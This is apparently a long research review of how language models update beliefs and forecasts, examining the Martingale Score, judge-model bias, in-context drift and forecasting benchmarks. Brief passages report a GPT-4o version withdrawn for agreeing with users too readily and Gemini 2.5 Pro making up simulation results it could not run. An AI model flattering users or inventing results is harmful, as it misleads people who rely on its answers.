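If the score measures entrenchment, a model that follows the prior-conforming prompt should score much higher. On forecasting questions, that prompt doubled the average score, and the critical-thinking prompt lowered it. But the prior-conforming prompt made little difference on r/ChangeMyView, and it lowered the average to about zero on paper acceptance.

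The drop may have occurred because some models argued for the same decision on nearly every paper. If a model's reasoning always ends at 80%, a belief that starts at 60% rises and one that starts at 90% falls, so the slope is negative. The score detects one-sided reasoning only if the side the model argues for depends on its initial belief.

Only DeepSeek R1 stood out among the models, with an average chain-of-thought score of 0.051 on r/ChangeMyView, compared with 0.112 for the other five. It was also the only one of the six trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length. He et al. acknowledge that they did not study this kind of reasoning systematically, and one model is not enough to tell whether the training caused the difference. Still, R1's lower score is a good reason not to assume that later reasoning models would score as high as GPT-4o or Llama 4.

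They also tested a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in the spring of 2025 because it agreed with users too readily. It scored 0.070 on r/ChangeMyView without a system prompt, almost the same as the 0.067 for the version in the main experiment. The Martingale Score therefore doesn't seem to detect this kind of flattery, although the prompts in the two tests were not identical.

### Whose belief does the judge report?

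The judge, GPT-4o, was told to act as an "independent third-party observer" and give its own probability that the answer was yes, once before the first step and again after reading each step. The first probability is therefore GPT-4o's guess from the question alone, even when the model under test is Llama or DeepSeek.

A positive score therefore means that reading the reasoning tends to push GPT-4o's probability further in the direction it already leaned. Entrenchment could cause this, but so could a difference in confidence between two models that broadly agree. Suppose GPT-4o gives an event 65% from the question alone, while Llama gives it 80% and argues for 80% throughout its reasoning. GPT-4o's probability rises towards 80% as it reads, although Llama's estimate never changed. If GPT-4o's probability likewise falls on questions where both models lean towards no, the score is positive.

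The judge also received all the steps in a single prompt. It was instructed to use only the steps up to the current one, but the prompt included the end of the reasoning. Even a small influence of the ending on the early ratings would raise the score. For example, suppose a belief starts at 50% and ends at either 60% or 40%, with no way of predicting which. A judge influenced by the ending might rate the start at 51% in the first case and 49% in the second, so higher starting beliefs would be followed by rises.

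To see how much this could matter, suppose that beliefs have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across questions, and that they then change unpredictably with a standard deviation of 10 points. The correct slope is zero. If a tenth of each later change leaks into the earlier rating, the slope becomes

(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.10²) / (0.20² + 0.1² × 0.10²) = 0.022,

which is more than half the mean for forecasting. Nobody has measured whether GPT-4o's ratings leak in this way. Researchers could prevent it by showing the judge one step at a time, in separate sessions.

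He and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-4o, by comparing its ratings with those of three other language models and two people, who each rated about 20 problems. The correlations were 0.75 to 0.78 for the models, and 0.88 and 0.72 for the people. The researchers conclude that bias in the judge is very unlikely to explain their results.

The correlations don't support so strong a conclusion. They compare levels of belief, so they mainly show that the judges give high probabilities to the same questions. Judges can do this and still disagree about how much each reasoning step should change the probability. A bias that all the judges share, such as starting too close to 50%, doesn't lower the correlations.

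The disagreement between judges also can't be mostly fresh random error at each step. With a correlation of 0.75, such error would give a perfect updater a measured slope of about −0.25, which would have outweighed the positive scores.

He and colleagues say they use "belief" loosely, to mean the confidence that a model's text expresses, and that one of their concerns is text that misleads users. Measuring how the reasoning affects a reader is reasonable for that purpose, but the score then describes an argument's effect on readers, and a model can write a one-sided argument without changing its own estimate.

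### Is the first answer a belief?

Interrupting the model after each paragraph to ask for its answer would avoid the judge, but it would still be unclear whether that answer is the right one to test. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) distinguishes two probabilities at each point in a chain of reasoning. The *commitment* is the probability that the model's answer would be correct if it had to answer immediately. The *verdict* is the probability that its final answer will be correct if it continues.

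Researchers can estimate the verdict by restarting the model many times from the same point and counting how often it reaches the right answer. The verdict can't violate the martingale property, however badly the model reasons, so testing it for predictable changes would reveal nothing about the model. If 60% of all continuations from a given point end correctly, the next paragraph of reasoning may raise the figure to 80% or lower it to 40%, but by the law of total probability the average over all possible next paragraphs must still be 60%.

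A model's commitment to an answer can change predictably as it reasons, and often should. For example, a model might get 50% of problems right when forced to answer immediately and 80% after working through them. Its commitment to the correct answer rises by 30 percentage points on average because the reasoning is useful.

Zhou and colleagues also show how far the two can diverge. They found 90 points at which a small reasoning model, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek R1's output, already had the right answer to a mathematics problem. Then they inserted a sentence into its reasoning that reported an error and gave a wrong answer. When the model had to answer immediately, it was right only 32% of the time. When it could continue reasoning, it ended with the right answer 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the insertion.

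Someone reading the reasoning at that point would have concluded that the model's belief had changed, but the model nearly always recovered the right answer. Similarly, an opening paragraph in the experiments of He and colleagues may state a considered opinion, or it may only be a starting point for the reasoning.

This evidence comes from small models solving mathematics problems, where a model can check its work. A model can't check a forecast in the same way, so its early statements might have more influence on the final answer. Researchers could test this by inserting a first opinion that the model did not choose and seeing whether the final forecast moves towards it.

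### Coin flips without reasoning

Another group of tests uses *in-context learning*, a language model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt, and so needs neither a judge nor reasoning. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested Llama 2, Mistral 7B, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

In one experiment, the prompt contained 50 simulated flips of a coin that landed heads 30%, 50% or 70% of the time. The model then continued the sequence one flip at a time, treating each flip it generated as if it had happened. These invented flips contain no information about the coin, so although a single continuation may change the model's prediction, its average prediction for a later flip, over many continuations, should equal its prediction for the first flip after the prompt.

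For example, a company might have results for 50 of the 100 patients in a drug trial and use a language model to simulate the rest, so that it can decide whether to stop early. If the model's predictions drift, its forecast for a given patient depends on whether the company simulates that patient 51st or 100th, although the order carries no information.

When the models generated 25 more flips, most passed, though GPT-4 was the main exception. When they generated 100, they failed more often. In a similar experiment with numbers from a normal distribution, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed when the data described patients' symptoms and diseases in words. Falck and colleagues call such drift an "introspective hallucination", because the model changes its prediction based only on its own output.

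They expected some failures on long sequences. If a model has a 1% chance of going off track at each flip, it has a 22% chance of doing so within 25 flips and a 63% chance within 100. They therefore gave more weight to the short sequences and removed outliers before testing.

Unlike the contradictions in earlier sections, this drift doesn't create a Dutch book. A model that writes one flip at a time gives a probability to every possible sequence, and these probabilities add up to 100%, so they are consistent in de Finetti's sense. Drift means the model treats the hundredth flip differently from the next one. This would be reasonable if somebody might swap the coin halfway through, but here all the flips came from the same coin.

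The test does avoid the problem Molavi identified, that a predictable change may come from wrong expectations about the news. Here the only news is the model's own output, which is sampled with exactly the probabilities the model gives it.

### Answering the same question repeatedly

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They told a model to work out how likely each option was, and then to list 100 answers drawn at random with those probabilities. Before each answer, they read the model's probability for every option directly from its output layer, which gives a probability to each possible next word or symbol. They needed no judge, and could average the probabilities over many lists.

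The experiments mainly used two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B. On a question from the CommonsenseQA benchmark, Llama's average probabilities changed substantially over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Llama had been instructed to ignore its previous answers, and if it had done so, the averages would not have drifted.

The researchers reduced the drift with "seed" answers. They asked the question five times in the normal way, added the five answers to the prompt, and then asked for the list. In the experiments with Llama, accuracy on CommonsenseQA was 78% when the model answered once in the normal way, 50% when its answers came from lists without seeds, and 78% with five seeds. The drop suggests that asking for a list disrupted the model's predictions, and that the probabilities it reached without seeds were worse than its usual ones.

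Kim and colleagues then removed the drift by training the model, without using correct answers. Their method picks two positions in the list, up to six places apart, and estimates the model's average probabilities at both. It then adjusts the model to move the earlier probabilities towards the later ones, which it holds fixed.

The remaining gap also limits how far the probabilities can drift. Let ε be the expected loss in logarithmic score from using the earlier probabilities if the later ones were true. Then no option's probability can differ between the two positions by more than √(ε/2). If ε is 0.02, for example, the difference is at most ten percentage points.

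Training reduced the drift in both models on all three benchmarks, and adding seed answers reduced it further. Accuracy hardly changed compared with asking once. The effect on *calibration*, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, was less clear. The table shows the calibration error, roughly the average gap between the two, so lower is better:

| Model and benchmark | Asked once | List with five seeds | Five seeds after training |
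|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, TinyMMLU | 0.246 | 0.128 | 0.157 |
| Llama, AI2-ARC | 0.125 | 0.126 | 0.085 |
| Llama, CommonsenseQA | 0.107 | 0.197 | 0.067 |
| OLMo, TinyMMLU | 0.335 | 0.151 | 0.299 |
| OLMo, AI2-ARC | 0.194 | 0.148 | 0.192 |
| OLMo, CommonsenseQA | 0.184 | 0.236 | 0.159 |

In all six cases, the trained models had lower calibration error than the original models asked once. But when the original models used the same number of seeds as the trained ones, the trained models had higher error in three of the six. In this second comparison, calibration improved for both models only on CommonsenseQA, the source of the training questions. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that less drift does not guarantee better calibration. A model can learn to start with wrong probabilities and keep repeating them.

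The coin flips and repeated answers give the model nothing to learn from, so a predictable change in its average prediction is a mistake. Reasoning, however, can legitimately change a prediction, for example when a model recalls a relevant fact or finishes a calculation. A model that passes Kim and colleagues' test may therefore still entrench when it reasons. A model might also reason well but be poor at writing lists of random answers. Kim and colleagues report only preliminary experiments on reasoning and leave the rest to future work.

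### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiments of He and colleagues on 2026 models. The closest study is by Akke and colleagues, who tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 as planners of chemistry and biology experiments. In each round, a model reasoned about which experiments to run next, chose a batch, and received the results. A judge read the reasoning and estimated the probability the model assigned to each ingredient being in the best combination.

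After the researchers corrected for noise in the judge's readings, the Martingale Scores were negative at every step, so the models seemed to overreact to new results instead of entrenching their existing beliefs. The pattern remained when the researchers disguised the chemistry as a choice among things like cars, trees and animals, so the models' knowledge of chemistry is unlikely to be the cause.

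Akke and colleagues also inferred beliefs from the experiments that the models chose, without using the judge. These beliefs correlated at 0.76 with the judge's readings and showed the same overreaction. This is a better check than agreement between judges because it compares what a model wrote with the experiments it chose.

The noise correction can't explain why their scores have the opposite sign to those of He and colleagues, since correcting for independent noise makes a slope more positive. But the two studies used different models and tasks. All five newer models reasoned at length and received real data between readings. Akke and colleagues suggest that models entrench when they reason without data and overreact when data arrive. Running the newer models on the original questions, without data, would test this.

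Not every study finds that models overreact to new evidence. *DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning with rules that have exceptions, tested how models update when evidence conflicts with their prior beliefs. It found significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type. The bias was usually stronger in tasks where sources conflicted and exceptions accumulated over several turns. The benchmark's tasks have definite answers that follow from the rules, whereas a few noisy laboratory results are easy to overinterpret.

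## Do models revise forecasts correctly when news arrives?

Reasoning alone should leave a forecast unchanged on average, but news should change it, sometimes by a lot. Nobody knows exactly how much a forecast should change after news about real events, so one test compares the model's reaction with the human crowd's. Other studies use artificial tasks, where Bayes' rule gives the exact answer.

### Headlines and the human crowd

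*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) introduced EvolveCast, a test that compares changes in a model's forecasts with changes in the crowd's forecasts on Metaculus. It contains 1,613 pairs, each with a yes-or-no question and a news item. Every question had at least 100 human forecasts.

To find relevant news, the researchers treated a new comment under a question as a sign that something might have happened. They searched for articles from the week before the comment and kept the one most similar to it. The model saw only that article's title and headline.

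The model made two forecasts for each pair, in separate prompts. The first prompt gave the date of the question, and the second gave the article's date and headline. The model answered on a scale from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 10 (almost certain), and the researchers converted each answer to a probability.

They tested three small reasoning models, which DeepSeek had made by training Qwen and Llama models on the output of DeepSeek R1, and compared each with an ordinary model from the same family. Each change counted as up, down or still. The table shows how often the model's change had the same label as the crowd's, the average squared difference between the two changes, and how much the squared distance between the model's forecast and the crowd's grew after the news:

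| Model | Same direction | Squared difference between changes | Growth in squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Qwen 1.5B | 25.3% | 0.0258 | 0.0232 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 23.7% | 0.0262 | 0.0238 |
| R1 Qwen 7B | 35.3% | 0.0232 | 0.0210 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.0% | 0.0256 | 0.0231 |
| R1 Llama 8B | 33.6% | 0.0237 | 0.0214 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.0% | 0.0267 | 0.0244 |

The reasoning models did better than the ordinary ones, but all six models' forecasts ended up further from the crowd's after the models read the news. Measuring the models' confidence from the probabilities of the words they produced gave similar results. Yuan and colleagues conclude that models often get the direction right but change their forecasts far too little.

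These figures don't support either half of that conclusion very well. Picking one of the three labels at random would match the crowd a third of the time, so the best two models were barely better than chance and the others were worse. But the scoring was harsh. Even a tiny change in the crowd's forecast counted as a movement, while a model on a ten-point scale can move only in steps of about ten percentage points. If the crowd went from 60% to 62% and the model answered 6 both times, the model was marked wrong.

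When the researchers asked only whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all, the 7B and 8B reasoning models agreed with the crowd 46.8% and 49.2% of the time. This is better than the one third expected from random guessing, but a model that always gave the most common answer might also beat that.

The squared differences can't show whether the models' changes were too small or too large. If the crowd's forecast rises by 20 points, a model that rises by 5 and a model that rises by 35 both score 0.0225. The results also don't include the score of a forecaster that never updates, which would be a useful comparison. The best evidence for under-response is that the two larger reasoning models tended to answer "still" when asked directly about the direction. But when the models gave probabilities, their forecasts often moved even though the crowd's had not.

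### How good is the crowd as a standard?

The crowd's change is measured from the date of the question to the date of the article, which may be months later, but the model sees only one headline. Suppose the crowd starts at 40%, falls to 20% after several setbacks, and rises to 25% when a favourable article appears. The recorded change is a fall of 15 points, so a model that sensibly raises its forecast after reading the headline counts as moving in the wrong direction.

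Yuan and colleagues also gave the reasoning models all the news items up to that date, in order. Agreement on direction fell from 35.3% to 32.4% for the 7B model and from 33.6% to 30.1% for the 8B model. So missing news doesn't explain all of the disagreement, but the models may have had trouble with the longer prompts. Telling them the crowd's current forecast didn't help either.

The researchers also rescaled the crowd's probabilities, using a formula that leaves 50% unchanged but turns 90% into 70% and 10% into 9%. If a model and the crowd both went from 50% to 90%, the model would appear to have moved twice as far. The formula is defined for the crowd's probability of the correct outcome, while the model's number is the probability of "yes". Taken literally, this would reverse the crowd's changes on every question that resolved to "no", though the definition may just be loosely worded.

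Yuan and colleagues prefer to judge forecasts against the crowd rather than the actual outcome, because a single outcome can make a reasonable forecast look bad. An event correctly given a 10% chance will sometimes happen. But this problem shrinks over many questions, where a proper scoring rule favours the forecaster with the right probabilities. The crowd may also react wrongly to news. The human forecasters Augenblick and Rabin studied moved their forecasts about 20% more than they should have, and a model that updated correctly would look under-responsive next to them.

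EvolveCast therefore shows that small models and the Metaculus crowd react differently to news, but it does not show that the models react too little. The largest of these models has only 8 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the models people would use for forecasting in 2026.

### When Bayes' rule gives the answer

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented a world in which the correct probabilities can be calculated, so they didn't need a crowd. In their ProteinWorld task, a model must identify which of eight fictional proteins a sample contains. The prompt gives the prior probability of each protein, its typical attributes, and how the result of each experiment depends on those attributes. After each of six experiments, the model sees all the results so far and gives a probability for every protein.

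The researchers measured the expected loss in logarithmic score from using the model's probabilities instead of the correct ones. They also compared the probability the model gave to the true protein with the probability an ideal Bayesian reasoner reached after choosing its own experiments.

Five open-weight models did badly when they had to answer without reasoning first. The newer ones often ranked the right protein highest but gave it too much or too little probability, so the problem wasn't simply under-response. By the end, the models on average gave the true protein at least 30 percentage points less probability than the ideal reasoner did.

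Three of the models could also reason before answering, and when they did, their probabilities became almost exactly right. Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal reasoner at every stage. Most of the remaining mistakes were arithmetic errors.

A harder version of the task has no simple formula for the answer and requires a simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified this but could not run one, so it made up the results. Once it could run Python code, it wrote a suitable simulation and did about as well as the ideal reasoner.

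Another test used the game of Twenty Questions, where the model tries to identify an animal by asking yes-or-no questions. The model's probabilities for the animals counted as correct if they followed by Bayes' rule from its own judgments, such as how likely the answer to "Does it swim?" is to be yes for an otter. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B was mostly consistent over ten answers, but without reasoning every model soon became inconsistent.

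Filbry and colleagues first checked whether models' probabilities were consistent enough to compare with a Bayesian answer. They made 30 sets of related questions from ForecastBench, ten for each of three rules: equivalent events must have equal probabilities, a complete set of exclusive outcomes must add up to 100%, and an event can't be more likely than something it implies. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B first answered the related questions in separate conversations. For almost every combination of model and rule, more than half of the sets allowed a Dutch book. When the models answered the related questions in a single conversation, the share fell to 10% for Gemini and to one set in 30 for Gemma.

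Andrews and Sarkar found the same pattern with stock returns. Filbry and colleagues attribute it to the lack of shared memory between conversations, since the models could apply the rules when they saw their earlier answers.

The ProteinWorld results show that modern reasoning models can do the calculations that updating requires. Forecasting from news is harder, because a headline doesn't come with the probability that it would have appeared if the event were going to happen. ProteinWorld also gives the model every result again at each stage, so the model can work out its answer from the beginning without having to abandon an opinion it has already stated.

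Models can also be trained to update better. Filbry and colleagues cite *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, by Qiu, Sha and others, as an example of fine-tuning models to make Bayesian updates in tasks where evidence arrives in stages. This training could teach a model to combine evidence, but the model would still have to judge how strong the evidence in each news item is.

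### Beliefs over a long game

Errors may also build up when evidence keeps arriving. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, studied this with Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in games where a model has to work out something hidden about its opponents.

In the simplest game, the opponent chooses between two moves, A and B, and follows one of two strategies described in the prompt. Suppose the first strategy plays A 80% of the time and the second plays it 40% of the time. Each A should then double the odds that the opponent is using the first strategy, whether it comes in round 1 or round 15. If a model starts at even odds, its odds should rise to 2 to 1 (67%) after one A and 4 to 1 (80%) after a second.

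The researchers asked the models what they believed and also trained a simple linear classifier to read the opponent's type from a model's internal activations just before it moved. They then compared each change in the log-odds with the change that Bayes' rule requires. The correlation between the two shows whether the model makes its larger changes at the right times. It can't detect under-response, because a model whose changes are always half the required size would still have a perfect correlation. The slope of the line relating the two would be 0.5 for that model, so it does detect under-response.

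The beliefs read from the activations were closer to Bayesian in the early rounds than the stated beliefs, but by round 10 their correlation had fallen to less than half its initial value. In a poker game and a word game with a hidden player, it fell that far by the third turn. For Llama in the simplest game, the slope began at about 1 and later dropped below 1, which means the model updated by the right amount at first and then too little.

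Random errors in reading the activations would lower the correlation but not the slope, so the slope is better evidence of under-response. But a classifier that can't register very strong beliefs could also produce a falling slope. It is also unclear how much the model's internal beliefs affect its play. When the researchers altered the activations to suggest that the opponent had a different strategy, the model's play shifted in the expected direction in only about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance.

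The researchers instructed the model to answer with a single letter, and they read these beliefs before it had written anything. Since reasoning made such a difference in ProteinWorld, a model that could work through the history in writing might not show the same decline.

### Is it better to apply Bayes' rule explicitly?

If models struggle to judge how far to move a forecast, one solution is to have them assess the evidence and use a formula to update the forecast. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) compared this with letting the model update in its own words.

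His agent searches the web in up to ten steps. At each step it writes down a probability, its level of confidence, the main evidence on both sides, and any open questions. The new probability doesn't have to follow from the old one by Bayes' rule.

For the explicit method, Gemini 3 Flash rated each set of search results twice from 0 to 10, once for how typical the results would be if the event were going to happen and once for how typical they would be if it were not. The formula adds 0.5 to each rating, to avoid dividing by zero, and multiplies the odds of the event by the ratio of the first to the second. If the ratings are 8 and 5, the ratio is 8.5/5.5, or 1.55, and a forecast of 50% rises to 61%.

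Several articles about the same announcement aren't independent evidence, so multiplying all their ratios would count the announcement several times. Murphy therefore raised each ratio to a power below 1. With a power of 0.35, which worked best in several versions, the same ratings move the forecast only from 50% to 54%.

Murphy compared the methods on the same search results for 80 ForecastBench questions. After conversion from his rescaled index, the Brier scores were about 0.136 for the starting forecasts, 0.117 for the best explicit method, and 0.088 for the agent's own updates. The explicit method did worse than the agent even though he had chosen the power that gave it the best score on these same questions. In one version, the best power was zero, which means ignoring the evidence.

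Bayes' rule gives the right answer only if the ratings reflect the true probabilities of seeing the evidence, so this doesn't count against the rule. "How typical is this article?" is a strange question, and a model may be much better at judging what an article implies for the forecast than at answering it. In ProteinWorld, the prompt supplied the probabilities, so following the rule worked.

On 400 question-date pairs, keeping a written belief raised the index by 3.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.0 for Gemini 3 Flash. The index fell by 0.4 for GPT-5.4, which could be due to chance. A perfect forecaster scores 100 on this index, and one that always answers 50% scores 50.

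A written belief can also swing widely. In one example, the question was whether the website WorldAtlas would show the name "Gulf of America" by July 2025. The agent started at 50%, dropped to 5% on general scepticism, and jumped to 65% after reading about the executive order that changed the name. It stayed there through several inconclusive searches, then submitted 28% after concluding that the site's static maps would take years to update. (The outcome was "no".)

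The squares of these changes add up to about 0.70, well above the 0.25 that correct updating from 50% should produce on average. Repeating the calculation over hundreds of Murphy's records could show whether the agent usually overreacts, which this single example can't do because he picked it for its interest.

### The same question on successive dates

An agent in ordinary use might forecast the same event every week for months. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) recreated this situation in *Forecast-Dojo* with 230 Polymarket events that began and ended between March and May 2026. They asked 12 models about each event on several dates and let the models search only news published by each date.

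The Brier score in this study sums the squared errors over all possible outcomes, so it can be as high as 2. Models with search tools averaged 0.670 on the earliest third of each event's dates and improved to 0.606 on the latest third. Without tools, the average score stayed near 0.769. Most of the improvement came when there was a lot of new evidence. From one date to the next, the score improved by 0.071 in the quarter of cases with the most new evidence and by 0.007 in the quarter with the least.

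The market's score improved much more, from 0.597 to 0.438. The models may have responded too weakly to the news, but they may also have failed to find it, and traders had access to information that was not in the archive.

In these runs, the models started from scratch on each date. In another set, they kept a notebook with their previous assessment and the evidence for it. If models cling to their earlier assessments, the notebook should have slowed their improvement, but it made little difference. The score fell by 0.059 with the notebook and 0.064 without it.

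In *FutureSim*, Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026) found stronger signs of anchoring. Their agents handled 330 questions at once over three simulated months, from late December 2025 to March 2026, and could revise any forecast on any day. The researchers started five agents from the same poor forecasts, made by the weakest of the five, Qwen3.6 Plus. All five ended with worse scores than they would have received for making no forecasts, although the stronger agents had beaten that score when they started from their own forecasts.

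In another comparison, GPT-5.5 named the right outcome for 24.8% of the questions after updating its forecasts through the whole period, and for 31.2% when it considered each question from scratch the day before it resolved. Goel and colleagues attribute the difference to inefficient adaptation.

Some of this may be neglect rather than entrenchment. An agent responsible for hundreds of questions may never return to a particular one, whereas GPT-5.5 made the fresh forecasts one question at a time. In early runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus made forecasts on the first day and then only advanced the calendar until the researchers prompted them to update. But some agents also treated their own old notes as established facts, which is closer to entrenchment.

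No published study appears to have tested whether language models' forecasts move too much over calendar time, or whether one change in a forecast predicts the next. *Forecast-Dojo* and *FutureSim* both measure accuracy, which can improve even if the changes are predictable.

Some of the necessary data may already exist. According to Ye and colleagues' comparison of benchmarks, Prophet Arena, which uses live prediction-market questions, collects forecasts from all models at a fixed series of points, while ForecastBench does not. But the same question can appear in more than one ForecastBench round. The 400 pairs Murphy used came from two rounds, two weeks apart, and contained only 355 different questions, so 45 appeared in both.

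The *Forecast-Dojo* records include four runs for each date, which would help to separate real changes of forecast from random variation. But Ye and colleagues excluded events whose market price had stayed nearly flat, and favoured dates when it had moved sharply. Even a perfect forecaster's predictions would probably seem to move too much on questions chosen this way. For a fair test, researchers would have to choose both the questions and the dates without knowing what happened later.

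### Are under-response and entrenchment the same fault?

A model that under-responds moves too little whichever way the evidence points. A model with entrenched beliefs resists evidence against its current view but accepts evidence for it. Suppose a model correctly gives an event an 80% chance, or odds of 4 to 1, and is about to receive news that should either double or halve those odds. The favourable news has a 60% chance of arriving. The under-responsive model in this table makes only half the correct change in log-odds, while the entrenched model does so only when the news is unfavourable:

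| | After favourable news | After unfavourable news | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct updating | 88.9% | 66.7% | 80.0% |
| Under-response | 85.0% | 73.9% | 80.5% |
| Entrenchment | 88.9% | 73.9% | 82.9% |

The average rises in both faulty cases, so the Martingale Score doesn't distinguish them. A researcher can instead compare how far the model moves on equally strong evidence for and against the outcome it already favors, or start the model at 50%, where it favors neither outcome. If evidence that should double the odds then raises the forecast to only 59% instead of 67%, the model is under-responding.

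Existing results suggest that entrenchment and under-responding to news are separate faults. He and colleagues found entrenchment while models reasoned without any news, so it can't have been a weak response to news. The newer models that Akke and colleagues tested overreacted to laboratory results, so a model can update badly without under-responding. The two faults could still share a cause in some settings, such as giving too much weight to a conclusion already in the prompt. That would explain why agents in *FutureSim* trusted their old notes.

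The evidence that models respond too little to news is weaker than the evidence that they update badly. It is clearest for Llama 3.1 70B late in a game, when the model had no chance to reason in writing. EvolveCast could provide a better test if its results were split by whether the news supported or contradicted the model's first forecast, but someone would first have to establish how much each headline should have changed that forecast.

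## Does consistency track accuracy once outcomes are known?

Once a set of questions has resolved, researchers can check whether the forecasters that contradicted themselves most were also the least accurate. They compute an average consistency violation and a Brier score for each forecaster, and correlate the two. Lower is better for both, so a positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters tend to be more accurate. Paleka and colleagues and Andrews and Sarkar both found positive correlations overall, and He and colleagues found one for the Martingale Score on forecasting questions. But the correlations come from only a few models, and something other than consistency may explain them.

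### Which checks track the Brier score?

Paleka and colleagues scored their forecasters on the 242 platform questions and on 1,000 of the news questions. The table shows how strongly the average violation of each check correlated with the Brier score:

| Check | Arbitrage, platform | Arbitrage, news | Frequentist, platform | Frequentist, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | 0.67 | −0.13 |
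| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| AndOr | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 | 0.24 | −0.31 |
| But | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Cond | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| CondCond | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| ExpEvidence | 0.20 | −0.11 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| All checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

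Consistency on Cond and CondCond, which test conditional probabilities, tracked accuracy well on both sets of questions. Consistency on Negation, the simplest check, tracked accuracy well on the platform questions, but on the news questions the forecasters that violated Negation more were slightly more accurate.

The correlation also depends on the metric. On the platform questions, the correlation for ExpEvidence was 0.20 using one metric and 0.77 using the other, for the same forecasts. A few very large contradictions may have dominated the arbitrage average.

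For comparison, the researchers also correlated the Brier scores with error rates on the college-level part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The correlations were 0.55 on the platform questions and 0.38 on the news questions. A test that has nothing to do with forecasting was therefore almost as good a guide as the combined arbitrage metric, though not as good as the combined frequentist metric. (They had to use the closest available MMLU result for each forecaster, and poor matches would have lowered these correlations.)

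The Brier score is an imperfect measure of accuracy. In *Pitfalls*, Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions about coin tosses and 50 about rare events that each happen 5% of the time. A forecaster that knows only these frequencies has an expected average score of about 0.149. If it learned to predict every rare event perfectly, its average would improve only to 0.125. It could improve as much by lowering its average on the coin tosses from 0.25 to about 0.20. The arbitrage metric, by contrast, gives extra weight to probabilities near 0 and 1. A forecaster may therefore do well on one measure and poorly on the other simply because they weight questions differently.

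### How precise are these correlations?

Paleka and colleagues list 15 forecasters, seven that answered directly and eight that reasoned first. They left out any with a Brier score worse than 0.25, such as Llama 3.1 8B without reasoning, because including very poor forecasters would have unfairly strengthened the correlation. They don't report how many remained.

If 14 remained, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from 0.13 to 0.87 for the arbitrage metric's correlation of 0.62, and from 0.03 to 0.84 for MMLU's correlation of 0.55. The data therefore can't show whether the arbitrage metric is a better guide than MMLU. The negative correlation for Negation on the news questions could also be zero or slightly positive, since its interval would run from −0.75 to 0.21.

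The evidence for Cond is stronger. Its correlation on the platform questions is 0.92, with an interval from 0.76 to 0.97. However, this is the highest of the 40 correlations for individual checks, and the highest of many noisy estimates is usually too high. Cond's correlation of 0.71 on the news questions is probably more realistic.

These intervals also assume that the forecasters are independent. The real uncertainty is larger because GPT-4o appears on the list three times, in two versions and with and without reasoning, and each size of Llama 3.1 appears twice.

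### Accuracy on stock returns

Andrews and Sarkar found a stronger relationship. Across their 15 models, the rank correlation between profit per unit stake and the Brier score was 0.91. The models differed much less in accuracy than in consistency. Their Brier scores ranged from 0.197 to 0.216, and 32 of the 105 pairs of models differed significantly in accuracy, compared with 101 in consistency.

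The narrow range of scores is unsurprising, since next-day stock returns are very hard to predict. Suppose returns were normally distributed, so that they fell in the four ranges 16%, 34%, 34% and 16% of the time. A forecaster that always gave these probabilities would have an expected Brier score of about 0.205 on the 14 events, near the middle of the models' scores.

This makes the correlation less impressive. A forecast's expected Brier score exceeds the best possible one by the squared distance between the forecast and the true probability. If no model can do much better than the usual frequencies, the models differ mainly in how far their forecasts are from those frequencies. When that gap varies from question to question, a model's 14 answers also become inconsistent, so the two measures partly count the same errors.

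Mistral Small 3.2, the least consistent model, had a mean profit of 0.1994. True probabilities are always consistent, so on average at least one of its 14 forecasts was about 20 percentage points from the truth. That error alone adds at least 0.1994²/14, or about 0.003, to its expected Brier score, compared with a gap of 0.019 between the best and worst models. Inconsistency accounts for more of that gap if it was spread over several forecasts.

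Leakage could also have contributed. Several of the models have knowledge cutoffs after the last trading day in the sample, and a model that had memorized the returns would be both accurate and consistent. The prompts didn't name the companies, and no model can have memorized many of the returns, because its Brier score would then have been far below 0.197. But the range of scores is so narrow that a little leakage could matter. Memorizing the returns on 5% of the stock-days would improve a model's score by about 0.010, or half the range. GPT-OSS-120B, the most consistent model, was released before the sample began, so leakage can't explain its result.

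### Does entrenchment predict worse forecasts?

He et al. compared the Brier score with the absolute value of the Martingale Score. Each data point was one combination of model, prompt, reasoning type and question type. On forecasting questions, combinations with a larger absolute Martingale Score had worse Brier scores. The relationship remained in regressions that controlled for question type, reasoning type, model or prompt.

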